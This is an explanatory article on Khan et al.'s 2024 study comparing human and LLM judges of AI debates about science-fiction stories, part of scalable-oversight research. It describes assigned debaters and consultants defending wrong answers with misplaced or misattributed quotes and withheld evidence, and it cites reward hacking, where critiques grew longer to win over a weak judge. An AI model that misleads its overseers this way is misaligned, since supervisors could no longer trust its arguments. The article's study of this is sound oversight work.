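# Human and LLM Judges of AI Debates in Khan et al. (2024)

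## What was the experiment, and who were the judges?

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had pairs of large language models (LLMs) debate questions about short stories. Judges who could not see the stories then picked an answer. Human judges were right 88% of the time, and the best LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, was right 76% of the time.

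The experiment is part of research on scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that know more or can do more than their supervisors. Khan et al.'s paper on the experiment won a Best Paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning.

### Why researchers test debate

Developers commonly steer language models toward wanted behaviour by having people label or rate their outputs. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to steer models when people cannot do this. Two AI systems make opposing statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system gains by exposing errors in the other's case. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which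 Irving and colleagues thought experiments would have to settle for each kind of task.

Irving and colleagues compared debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by a superhuman program is good. But if a second copy of the program plays the best reply and the two continue to the end, the novice can count the score. Irving and colleagues also gave a version of the argument from complexity theory. A judge with a modest (polynomial) amount of computing time who checks one system's answer can settle any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once someone supplies them. The same judge watching a debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes NP and perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. People are not algorithms and language models are not perfect players, so we can learn little from the theorem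 about whether debate works in practice. Researchers are still testing that, most recently in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

Khan and colleagues tested a looser form of the idea, in which existing models debated without further training and judges weighed the full transcript. Irving and colleagues had wanted to train models through debate, and in their strict version the judge needs to check only one small part of the dispute to validate the whole.

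### The task

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). They hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to read whole texts and write four-option multiple-choice questions. Two groups of annotators then tried the questions. One group read the text without a time limit, while the other had 40 seconds to skim or search it and 5 more to answer. Pang and colleagues put questions that most of the timed annotators got wrong into a HARD subset, which holds 3,360 of the 6,737 questions. The untimed annotators also said whether each question had a single best answer, and which wrong option was the best "distractor".

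Khan and colleagues used only the science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of free electronic texts. The median story runs to about 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or somewhat over 5,000 words. Most of the stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so the human judges were unlikely to have read them. A question had to pass five filters:

- Every unhurried annotator chose the correct answer.
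- Fewer than half of the hurried annotators did.
- Every unhurried annotator called the question answerable and unambiguous.
- The annotators' average rating of how much of the text a reader needs was at least 1.5, on a four-step scale that starts at "a sentence or two".
- The question writer's own answer agreed with the annotators' majority.

Khan and colleagues then cut the four options to two, the correct answer and the best distractor, so that random guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the human experiments, they also read every question and dropped those that made no sense with two options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. Each story could appear only once, because judges would remember the plot from an earlier question. That left 200 questions for all the human experiments, of which 47 went into the final test.

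Only the debaters could read the story, and this information asymmetry made the judge a non-expert. Khan and colleagues took this design from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, it had the same abilities as when it was a debater and lacked only the text. The design imitates one way a future system might surpass its supervisor, by having more information, but leaves out others, such as better reasoning.

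Before hiding a story from the judge, Khan and colleagues tried other setups, with little success. When GPT-4 judged debates between GPT-4 debaters who had the same information it did, it did worse than a model answering alone on nine of ten standard benchmarks. A weaker judge, Anthropic's Claude 2, gained nothing from debates between GPT-4 models on general-knowledge questions. A judge who can attempt the question unaided can ignore the debate, so hiding the story makes the judge rely on the debaters. Debaters also gave up less often on QuALITY questions. Models trained to be honest often concede when told to defend a falsehood, but a long story usually contains some lines that seem to favour the most tempting wrong answer.

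### One debate, step by step

Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo receive the story, the question and both answers. Each gets one answer to defend, and the prompts are otherwise nearly identical and don't indicate which answer is right. Each debater first writes notes that neither the opponent nor the judge sees, and then both write an opening argument at the same time. In the second round each reads the other's opening and attacks it, and in the third each replies to the attack. Each argument is limited to 150 words, so the transcript is at most 900 words. The judge then reads all three rounds and picks an answer.

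Debaters can support their claims with quotations. A program searches the story for each marked quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labels it verified if it finds an exact match and unverified if it doesn't. Human judges see verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow. Without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was true, and the judge would have no way to find out.

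One sample debate is about the role of a girl called Teena in the first two chapters of a story. In both answers, she is the friend and neighbour of a boy named Eddie and joins him on a hike. In the correct answer, they look for uranium, find no radioactivity and eat lunch, while in the incorrect one, Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes.

Debater A, arguing for the correct answer, opened with lines about the morning's search and the sandwiches. Debater B opened with a passage in which Eddie explains how atomic scientists make elements radioactive. In the second round, A replied that this explanation comes later, at dinner, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. B, writing at the same time, quoted more of Eddie's physics and called the hike an "educational journey". In the last round, A repeated that B had the order of events wrong, and B now claimed only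 that Teena keeps learning throughout the story. The human judge concluded that the isotope conversation seemed to happen at dinner, and chose A with 85% confidence.

B's opening passage does appear in the story, but at a different point than B's argument needed. The quote check confirms only that words occur in the text, not when they occur or who speaks them. In another sample debate, about what a character named Paul is doing in Tangier, the debater defending the wrong answer attributed one of the narrator's lines to Paul. The judge saw the line highlighted as a quotation, noted that no verified text showed who was speaking, and chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence.

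### How the debaters became more persuasive

Khan and colleagues strengthened the debaters with best-of-N sampling, in which the model wrote 16 candidate arguments for every turn. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, prompted to act as a judge without access to the story, evaluated each candidate alongside a dummy reply from the opponent ("My answer is the best choice and my opponent is wrong"). A candidate's score was the logarithm of the probability that this preference model gave to the debater's side, and only the highest-scoring candidate went into the transcript.

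Khan and colleagues print two such candidates from a debate about whether the narrator, Corrigan, sees Ildwar Gorb, a self-proclaimed alien, as a hero. Both argue that he does not. One scored −0.00015 and the other −0.048, which correspond to probabilities of about 99.98% and 95.3%, so the first ranked higher. The procedure does not use the correct answer. It favors whatever convinces GPT-4-Turbo, whether the debater is right or wrong.

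### Consultancy, and who asks the questions

As a baseline for debate, Khan and colleagues used consultancy, a protocol from Michael and colleagues in which one model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The judge knows this and can question the consultant between rounds. Like debate, consultancy runs for three rounds, and the consultant may use 300 words per round, so the judge reads about as much argument as in a debate. The consultants, like the debaters, were GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16.

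Khan and colleagues ran both protocols in a static form, where the judge only reads a finished transcript, and in an interactive form, where the judge can ask questions. They used the two forms because asking questions might help the judge regardless of the protocol.

| Protocol | Who argues | Who comments or asks between rounds | Who picks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Two debaters | Nobody | Human judge |
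| Interactive debate | Two debaters | Human judge | Human judge |
| Static consultancy | One consultant | GPT-4-Turbo | Human judge |
| Interactive consultancy | One consultant | Human judge | Human judge |

In one interactive consultancy, the consultant had to defend the false claim that a senator had "chewed out" a man named Conners. The judge asked for text that mentioned a senator, and the consultant gave a line about a senator's secretary. The judge then asked whether the story contained any confrontation with the senator. The consultant admitted that it did not specify one and appealed to what the context implied, and the judge chose the other answer with 85% confidence. Asking the right question was enough in this case, but a consultant can also leave out the line that would settle the answer, and a judge who has never seen the story may not know to ask for it.

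### The human judges

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through Pareto, a platform that finds annotators by referral. All were fluent in English, and Pareto had vetted them for general reasoning skills. They earned $35 an hour, including during training.

In the first week, each person judged 24 easy questions about articles from *Slate* magazine, six in each of the four protocols, and saw the correct answer after every one. In the second week, they judged 24 hard questions about the science-fiction stories without seeing the answers. Khan and colleagues then reduced the group to 21 by removing everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges and everyone whose written explanations they had rated as low-quality. They chose not to consider accuracy, because someone supervising a system that knows more than they do would have no answer key for selecting judges. When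 they checked afterwards, agreement and accuracy ranked the workers in much the same order.

The judges gave their verdicts as probabilities from 5% to 95%, in steps of five, but could not choose 50%. Khan and colleagues wanted these probabilities to be well calibrated, meaning that a judge who reports 80% should be right about 80% of the time. At first they displayed a score that rewards calibration, but many judges thought they could raise it by always being as confident as possible. Khan and colleagues then removed the score and had all the judges spend one to two hours playing a calibration training game from the forecasting site Metaculus.

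The judges then completed seven more practice batches over five weeks, making 2,362 judgements in all, or roughly 110 each. During this time, Khan and colleagues adjusted the prompts, models and word limits. Nobody told the judges whether their answers in these batches were right.

The final test began on 20 December 2023 and ran for four weeks. Each judge received the same 47 questions and saw each one in only one protocol, but the pairing of questions and protocols varied between judges. The software randomised the order of the answers and generated a new transcript every time, so two judges with the same question and protocol read different arguments. Judges had to explain every verdict in writing. They returned 953 of a possible 987 judgements, or about 240 per protocol.

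### The LLM judges

The four LLM judges were OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and older GPT-3.5-Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, and Mixtral 8x7B from the French company Mistral. All were 2023 models. For the main comparison, they had no training week, practice batches or worked examples. Each received a prompt explaining that it had not read the story and instructing it to trust only verified quotes and to think through each side's strengths and weaknesses before answering A or B.

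With an early version of the judge prompt, the judge model gave unverified quotes as much weight as verified ones, so Khan and colleagues made the instructions more explicit. They then tested them by altering transcripts. When they relabelled the correct debater's quotes as unverified, accuracy fell, as it should if the judge is using the labels.

LLM judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position. Khan and colleagues therefore ran every LLM judgement twice, once in the original order and once with the answers and debaters swapped, and averaged the results. In the static debates, the debaters never referred to themselves or their opponents by name or letter, so swapping them did not require a new debate. The human judges read each transcript once.

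The LLM judges answered the same 47 questions as the human judges, so the two could be compared. Khan and colleagues also ran the LLM judges on a separate set of 400 questions, which would have cost too much with people. Two further conditions set the range in which a judge's accuracy should fall. A naive judge sees only the question and the two answers, while an expert judge also reads the whole story. The naive condition also shows whether a model already knows the dataset from its training. Khan and colleagues ran both conditions with LLMs but only the naive one with people, on a separate batch of 24 questions. For human experts, they used the 89% accuracy that Pang and colleagues had measured on the HARD subset among annotators with access to the text.

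## How large was the gap, and how certain is it?

After reading a debate, people picked the right answer 12 percentage points more often than GPT-4-Turbo did. The gap was twice as large in consultancy, but GPT-4-Turbo did better than people when the judges could read the story.

| Condition | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (question and answers only) | 60% | 48% | 12 |
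| Consultancy | 78% | 54% | 24 |
| Static debate | 88% | 76% | 12 |
| Interactive debate | 88% | Lower than in static debate | More than 12 |
| With the full story | 89% | 92.5% | −3.5 |

The 89% for people is Pang and colleagues' figure for the whole HARD subset. Khan and colleagues filtered their questions more strictly and expect people with the text to score higher on them, so the last row does not show that GPT-4-Turbo reads better than people.

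Human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because a judge can use questions to steer a debate towards whatever is still unclear. On the larger set of 400 questions, the LLM judges did worse in interactive debates, where GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters.

GPT-4-Turbo was the strongest LLM judge, so the gap between people and the other models was even wider. On the 400 questions, more capable LLM judges benefited more from debates, but a more capable LLM judge made little difference in consultancy.

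### What the 12 points mean

In debate, people were wrong 12% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo 24% of the time, so people made half as many errors. But people were also 12 points more accurate in the naive baseline, where neither had a transcript. Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both, so on these figures people did not gain more from reading a debate than the model did.

People's lead over GPT-4-Turbo was larger with a debate than without a transcript when measured in odds (right answers per wrong answer), although the gap in percentage points was the same. Odds account for the fact that a judge at 76% has fewer errors left to remove than a judge at 48%. Without a transcript, people gave 1.5 right answers for every wrong one and GPT-4-Turbo gave 0.9, a ratio of about 1.6. With a debate, the figures were 7.3 and 3.2, a ratio of about 2.3.

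Khan and colleagues use a third measure, the "performance gap recovered", which divides a protocol's gain over the naive baseline by the gain from reading the full text. They report that debate recovered 60% of the gap for LLM judges on the 400 questions, and the percentages in the table give 63% for GPT-4-Turbo. The same calculation for human judges gives 97%, but only if 89% is the highest they could score with the text. If they could score 100%, debate recovered 70%.

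The human naive baseline is also the least reliable figure in the table, because its 480 judgements cover only the separate batch of 24 questions. A few questions where the wrong answer sounds more plausible could move it by several points. The matching 12-point gaps may therefore be partly coincidental.

In consultancy, human judges improved on their naive score by 18 points, clearly more than GPT-4-Turbo, which improved by 6.

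### Did people and models read the same transcripts?

If people and models judged different debates, some of the difference in their accuracy could come from the debates rather than the judges, because a debater arguing for the right answer sometimes finds the decisive quotation and sometimes misses it.

Each human judgement had its own transcript, so the human figure for static debate is an average over roughly 240 different debates. Khan and colleagues state that GPT-4-Turbo judged the transcripts the humans had seen when they analysed its confidence in its verdicts, but they don't say this about the headline accuracies. They describe those only as LLM results "on the human dataset", which could mean the same questions or the same debates.

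The published code suggests that the LLM judges read new debates rather than the ones from the human trial. According to ucl-dark's *LLM Debate*, the repository in which Khan and colleagues released the code, one script reproduces the LLM results in the paper's main chart. The instructions warn users to watch their OpenAI usage limit because the script uses best-of-16. Best-of-16 adds to usage when debaters write arguments, not when a judge reads finished ones, so the script seems to generate its own debates. This is still indirect evidence about the original runs. The repository also contains the debates from the human trial, so other researchers could run an LLM judge on exactly what people read.

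It is also unclear which questions the 76% refers to. Khan and colleagues give the unrounded accuracy as 75.6%, next to 92.5% for a judge with the text. They introduce both as results from two test sets, one small and one large, but don't say which set these two numbers come from. Their labels are also inconsistent. The methods section uses "T_H" for a set of 153 questions and "D_H" for the 47, while the appendix and ucl-dark use "T_H" for the 47.

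The headline figure for the model may come from the 400 questions and the human figure from the 47. At two verdicts per question, an LLM judge gives 94 verdicts on 47 questions, and no whole number of correct verdicts out of 94 rounds to 75.6% or 92.5%. With 400 questions there are 800 verdicts, and 605 and 740 correct ones give those percentages. Both sets passed the same main filters, and Khan and colleagues report that people also beat the LLM judges in every protocol in the chart based on the human question set. The gap on shared questions could still differ from 12 points.

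### Could the gap be due to chance?

Khan and colleagues report two p-values for their human results, 0.001 for the static protocols and 0.048 for the interactive ones. Both are for comparisons of debate with consultancy, so neither shows whether people are better judges than LLMs. The paper does not report the estimates below, which are rough calculations from its published percentages.

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). An accuracy of 76% on 47 questions has a standard error of 6.2 percentage points. The second verdict on each debate adds no new questions, so n stays at 47.

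The standard error of the human figure is harder to estimate, because the roughly 240 judgements involve the same 47 questions and 21 people and so are not independent. Treating them as independent gives 2.1 points. Counting each question only once gives 4.7 points, which is too cautious because several people judged each question from different transcripts. The true value probably lies in between.

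| Human figure based on | LLM figure based on | Approximate 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 47 questions | 47 questions | −3 to 27 points |
| 240 judgements | 47 questions | −1 to 25 points |
| 47 questions | 400 questions | 2 to 22 points |
| 240 judgements | 400 questions | 6 to 18 points |

If the 76% comes from 47 questions, the interval for the gap just reaches zero, so the debate result alone does not rule out that people and GPT-4-Turbo were equally good judges. If it comes from 400 questions, people were very likely better, by anywhere from a few percentage points to about 20.

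These intervals treat the two accuracies as independent. If both kinds of judge answered the same 47 questions, a paired analysis would compare them question by question, which would remove most of the effect of unusually hard questions that lower both accuracies. In the first row of the table, a correlation of about 0.4 between human and LLM results on the same question would be enough to put the whole interval above zero. Running the LLM judge on several debates per question would narrow the interval further.

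A small rerun shows how much results can vary with so few questions. Fleming's *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* used the published code on 40 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and judge and without best-of-N. The judge was right on 33 of the 40 static debates (82.5%) and 30 of the interactive ones. It got 16 right with no transcript and 34 with the story. Less persuasive debaters led to lower judge accuracy in the original study, which suggests that Fleming's static result, without best-of-N, would fall below the original 76%. It was 6.5 points higher, or about one standard error.

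Other evidence makes chance a less likely explanation. Human judges scored higher than LLM judges in every protocol. In consultancy, even the most cautious count, with 47 questions on each side, gives an interval for the gap of roughly 5 to 43 points, which excludes zero. But the protocols share questions and judges, so their results are not independent evidence.

The human score was also consistent across batches. Six of the practice batches included static debates, on 128 other questions, and human accuracy was between 86% and 92% in each of them and in the final test. A human score near 76% would have been well below all of these results, so most of the remaining doubt is about the LLM score.

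### Debate against consultancy

In the study's main comparison, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, by 10 percentage points for people and 22 for GPT-4-Turbo. The interactive result for people is only just significant at the 0.05 level, but debate also came out ahead in every earlier batch that included both protocols.

Consultancy accuracy is an average of two very different situations. A trusting judge does well when the consultant defends the right answer and badly when it defends the wrong one. In Fleming's rerun, the judge was right 39 times out of 40 with a correct consultant and 13 times out of 40 with an incorrect one. That averages to 65%, although Fleming's table gives 57.5% because of an addition error. Incorrect consultants also caused the human judges' low scores. These judges differed more from one another in consultancy than in debate, mainly because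 incorrect consultants misled some of them much more easily than others.

The difference between the protocols depends on how persuasive the models are. To measure persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models by varying how many candidate arguments each debater sampled and whether a critic helped revise them. The debaters competed in a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo, and each received a rating under the Elo system used in chess. A debater rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ with probability 1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)), so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Calculating the ratings does not require knowing the right answers, because a debater wins whenever the judge chooses its side.

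Using the correct answers, Khan and colleagues then found that debaters earned higher ratings when they defended the truth, and that this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. When copies of the same debater argued against each other on a separate set of 400 questions, judge accuracy rose with the debater's rating.

In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for correct answers, so selecting for persuasiveness mostly improves their arguments for wrong ones. In a debate, an equally persuasive opponent can rebut those arguments.

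The 24-point gap between people and GPT-4-Turbo in consultancy applies to consultants using best-of-16, where GPT-4-Turbo both selected the arguments and judged them. Fleming's consultants didn't use this selection, and judge accuracy was 65%, well above the original 54%, although with 40 questions some of that difference could be noise.

### How well the judges knew when they were right

The human judges were underconfident in debates, meaning they were right more often than their stated probabilities implied. Their probabilities were also more accurate in debate than in consultancy, as measured by the Brier score (the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome). Confidence matters because a supervisor who makes mistakes is more useful if they are unsure when they are wrong, since someone can then check the doubtful cases.

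Khan and colleagues tested the effect of discarding every static-debate judgement with a confidence below 75%. This left 65% of the judgements, of which 94% were correct. Since overall accuracy was 88%, about 77% of the discarded judgements must have been correct, although the judges had given them confidences of only 55% to 70%. Debate beat consultancy at every cut-off that Khan and colleagues tried.

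GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident in every protocol. For the headline results, the model reasoned before answering, but in this analysis, which used the transcripts people had read, it had to answer A or B immediately. Khan and colleagues took its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two letters. Discarding its less confident verdicts raised accuracy less than it did with people, especially in consultancy, where even its most confident verdicts were not very accurate. Its confidence was also a poor guide to whether a verdict would stay the same if the answers were swapped. On average it was less confident when swapping them changed its choice, but Khan and colleagues found many cases in which it reversed its decision and was more than 98% confident both times.

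Confidence also helps when several judges answer the same question. Khan and colleagues added up the confidence that different people placed in each answer and chose the answer with the higher total. With up to six judgements per question, this raised human accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each person had read a different debate, so pooling may have compensated for weak debating as well as judging mistakes. For GPT-4-Turbo, a majority vote over three judgements added about 4 points on the 400 questions, and further votes added nothing.

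## Why did the human judges do better?

Khan and colleagues did not test what caused the gap. They think LLMs are poor at deliberation, so trivial features of one side's case can mislead them, especially the weaker models. But the human judges also had more preparation than the models, and an LLM had selected the arguments that both read.

### Weaknesses of the LLM judges

The LLM judges preferred longer arguments. Khan and colleagues had debaters aim for 100, 200 or 300 words per argument in a tournament on 291 questions, and GPT-4-Turbo as judge rated the longer ones higher. This made it hard to tell whether a new debating method produced better arguments or only longer ones. They therefore asked for 100 words and rejected arguments under 70 or over 150. Both sides of every debate in the final test had the same limit, so length probably explains little of the 12-point gap.

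Answer order affected GPT-3.5-Turbo the most. GPT-4-Turbo was about as sensitive to it as the human judges were, and without a transcript the humans were more sensitive, so order is a poor explanation for the main accuracy gap between human and LLM judges. Judging every debate in both orders prevents a favorable order from inflating the score, but it doesn't remove the mistakes that order causes. A judge that always picks the first answer is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 50%.

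With the stricter prompt, the LLM judges discounted unverified quotes, but another experiment suggests that GPT-4-Turbo still gave too much weight to the debaters' arguments. Khan and colleagues compared debates containing only quotes, only arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo was most accurate with quotes alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because people find them more natural to read. They didn't repeat the comparison with human judges, but 13 of the 16 who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotes. If they did, misleading arguments would have harmed their accuracy less.

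More rounds did not help the LLM judges either. In debates of up to six rounds, GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same. Khan and colleagues kept three rounds because debaters need that many to make a case, attack the other side and reply. They blame the weaker judges' decline on poor deliberation, but they also suspect that debaters arguing for the correct answer failed to bring new and better quotations into the later rounds. Seven of the 16 people surveyed wanted more than three rounds. It is unknown whether more rounds would have made human judges more accurate, since every human experiment used three.

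A judge can benefit from debate without benefiting from extra rounds. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model propose solutions to programming and logic problems and another criticise them. Debate made the judge more accurate in three of five pairings of models, and in those three, removing the rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. In the other two pairings, the judges tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. GPT-4-Turbo may have had a similar weakness in 2023, although it couldn't see the story and so could check claims only against the quotations.

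Deliberation seems to matter. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a judge model that reasoned before its verdict was less affected by most irrelevant cues, and its consistency rose from 83–91% to 91–94%. But GPT-4-Turbo had already reasoned before giving the verdicts behind Khan et al.'s headline results, so a complete lack of reasoning cannot explain why the human judges did better.

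More capable models were better judges, however strong the debaters were. One tournament match set GPT-4-Turbo, choosing from 32 candidate arguments, against the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, choosing from eight. The stronger debater won 82% of the time with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 75% with Claude 2.1 and 70% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Weaker judges were evidently less able to tell good arguments from bad ones, and human judges may have been better at this than all three models.

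Some of these weaknesses are smaller in newer LLM judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared two older LLM judges with five from 2026. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts by the older judges, beyond what chance would produce, but at most 6 by the newer ones. The newer judges also penalised padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded. However, an emotional tone or an invented citation could still lead them to choose the worse answer.

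A judge's preference for longer arguments can still cause problems when debaters are trained against that judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to criticise mathematical solutions, with a weaker LLM as the judge. Without a word limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this.

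### Unequal preparation

The human judges had a week of training with feedback, a selection round and weeks of practice, while the LLM judges had only a prompt, though Khan and colleagues revised it several times. They also tried adding example debates to the prompt, each with the letter of the correct answer. These examples came from debates between people that Michael and colleagues had collected. Four examples raised the accuracy of GPT-4-Turbo, the best model, by about 6 points, half the headline gap between human and LLM judges. More examples either didn't help or lowered its accuracy, and any number of examples made GPT-3.5-Turbo less accurate.

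The comparison with human training is fairly close, because the human judges had also seen the correct answers to 12 practice debates. But examples may not help in every setting. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested four LLM judges on nine tasks and found that worked examples and step-by-step reasoning had little effect. They suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to language models, since developers mostly fine-tune them to answer questions directly. If so, a few examples might not make up for that unfamiliarity.

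Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from the same human debates. When they trained it to output only the letter of the correct answer, it became about as accurate as Claude 2.1 without fine-tuning. When they trained it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning, its accuracy fell. They think imitation kept the model from learning to deliberate in a way that worked for it. They didn't fine-tune GPT-4-Turbo, so we don't know how much training could have reduced its 12-point deficit.

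The human judges' long practice period probably contributed little to their higher accuracy. They were already at least 86% accurate in the first practice batch and received no feedback after that. The week of training could have mattered more, as could selecting judges partly for agreement, which correlated with accuracy.

People gained more than GPT-4-Turbo did from combining several verdicts, so combining them does not close the gap. For people, weighting each vote by the judge's confidence worked best, but a simple majority and taking the most confident judge's answer also helped. The comparison favours people, because each had read a different debate on the question, while GPT-4-Turbo voted repeatedly on the same one. Repeated votes by one model also tend to repeat its mistakes. Even with more recent models, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*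 reports no significant gain from enlarging LLM panels from three judges to seven.

### Debaters tuned to the LLM judge

Best-of-16 sampling could have put GPT-4-Turbo at a disadvantage, because it selected the arguments in the transcripts, including those for wrong answers, by how well they convinced GPT-4-Turbo rather than people.

The paper's main finding is that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, which suggests that this selection helps the judge in a debate. One likely reason is that the more persuasive debaters used more verified quotations and invented fewer, and the story usually has better quotations for the correct answer. In consultancy, persuasiveness lowered accuracy, so tuning may still have contributed to GPT-4-Turbo's poor result there.

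Khan and colleagues tested the effect of tuning more directly by having GPT-4-Base, the version of GPT-4 without fine-tuning for chat, select the arguments. GPT-4-Turbo then judged the debates less accurately than when it had selected the arguments itself. If tuning had handicapped GPT-4-Turbo, we would expect the opposite. But GPT-4-Base was a poor selector. When Khan and colleagues tried it as a judge, it always chose answer A. The lower accuracy could therefore be due to badly chosen arguments rather than a mismatch between selector and judge.

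Two other results are evidence against a handicap. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did not select any of the arguments, also judged more accurately when the debaters were more persuasive. In one of the human judges' practice batches, GPT-4-Base selected the arguments, but human accuracy stayed within its usual range of 86–92%.

Later work supports the link between persuasiveness and accuracy but finds a smaller effect. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but that best-of-N made little difference. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), researchers trained a model to win debates instead of selecting among its arguments. Judge accuracy rose by 4 points, with no similar improvement in consultancy.

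People and LLMs may still find different arguments persuasive. Khan and colleagues gave the human judges 32 questions argued by two weaker models, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. LLM judges' decisions had given these debaters Elo ratings of 79 and −60, compared with 141 for the GPT-4-Turbo debater in the final test. By those ratings, the Claude debater should beat the GPT-3.5-Turbo debater about 69% of the time but lose to the GPT-4-Turbo debater only about 59% of the time.

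Human judges of debates were less accurate with both weaker models than in any experiment with GPT-4 debaters, so persuasiveness as measured by LLMs does affect how accurately people judge. But the two weaker models gave very similar results, even though their ratings differed by more than twice as much as those of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues concluded that human judges would rank the debaters differently from LLM judges. The evidence for this is weak, because the 519 judgements were spread over two models and two protocols, and people never judged the models against each other.

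LLM judges also ranked debaters differently from one another. GPT-4-Turbo ranked one debater, a version of itself that revised its arguments after criticism, eighth out of 20, while GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked it fourth. Differences in which arguments judges favor are therefore not unique to humans, and they don't by themselves make a judge more accurate.

### What limited the human judges

The human judges chose the wrong answer in 161 of their 953 judgements. For each wrong judgement, Khan and colleagues read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant part of the story, and recorded what had gone wrong. The table gives the main causes as a share of the wrong judgements in each protocol. A wrong judgement could have several causes.

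| Cause of the mistake | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The correct side chose poor quotations | 67% | 13% |
| The correct debater did not properly answer the opponent | 26% | – |
| Quotations could not easily show the correct answer | 26% | 5% |
| The judge misread the transcript or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| The story only implied the correct answer | 14% | 4% |
| The judge could not get key evidence from an incorrect consultant | – | 74% |
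| The judge trusted an incorrect consultant without plausible evidence | – | 14% |

In debates, the most common problem was the correct debater's use of evidence. Often the story contained a line that would have settled the question, but the debater didn't quote it or repeated old quotations in later rounds. Inattentive judges contributed to a quarter of the mistakes. Since people were wrong in only 12% of debates, perfect attention would have raised their accuracy by about 3 points at most. Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters, rather than the judges, were the main obstacle to higher human accuracy. But Khan and colleagues knew the right answers when they assigned the causes, which can make a missing quotation seem more obvious than it was.

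Weak debating cannot explain why GPT-4-Turbo did worse than people. The same debaters produced the arguments for both, so poor quotations should have lowered their accuracy by about the same amount. GPT-4-Turbo was wrong twice as often as people, so at least half of its mistakes came in the kind of debate that people usually judged correctly. Khan and colleagues don't break down its mistakes in the same way, so we can't tell whether it overlooked evidence, was misled by the prose or failed to weigh one side against the other.

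### Which explanations fit best

The human judges probably did better mainly because the models of 2023 were weaker judges. More capable LLM judges were more accurate, and even the best one did better when it saw quotations without the debaters' prose. Unequal preparation probably explains part of the gap too, since GPT-4-Turbo improved a lot when given four examples. The evidence is weaker that answer order, argument length or tuned debaters caused the gap in debate.

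The experiment cannot show how much of the human judges' advantage came from ability and how much from training, because Khan and colleagues did not give GPT-4-Turbo comparable training or have untrained people judge the same debates. It is also unclear how much of the advantage was specific to judging debates. People were already 12 points ahead when they saw only the question and the answers, so some of their lead may have come from a better sense of which answer sounded like part of a story.

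## Have later studies found the same gap?

Two later studies had both people and LLMs judge AI debates, and neither found the human lead that Khan et al. (2024) reported. On claims about COVID-19, people and GPT-4o were about equally accurate. On claims about technology, most LLM judges were far more accurate than people, although people's accuracy rose more after reading a debate.

A judge's gain is the improvement in accuracy over what the judge scores without a debate. Final accuracy also depends on what the judge already knew, so a judge who knows the answer beforehand can finish at 95% without learning anything, and one who starts at 40% can learn a lot and still finish close to guessing. In Khan et al. (2024), human and LLM judges both gained 28 points and differed only in final accuracy.

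### Debates between people

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, which came out a few months before Khan et al.'s paper, people both debated and judged. Twelve of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In 91% of debates, their first stated probability was between 45% and 55%, so they gained roughly 34 points over the course of a debate.

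When GPT-4 argued, human judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Michael and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-4's use of evidence. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the human debaters, and about a third of what it quoted in debates had already appeared.

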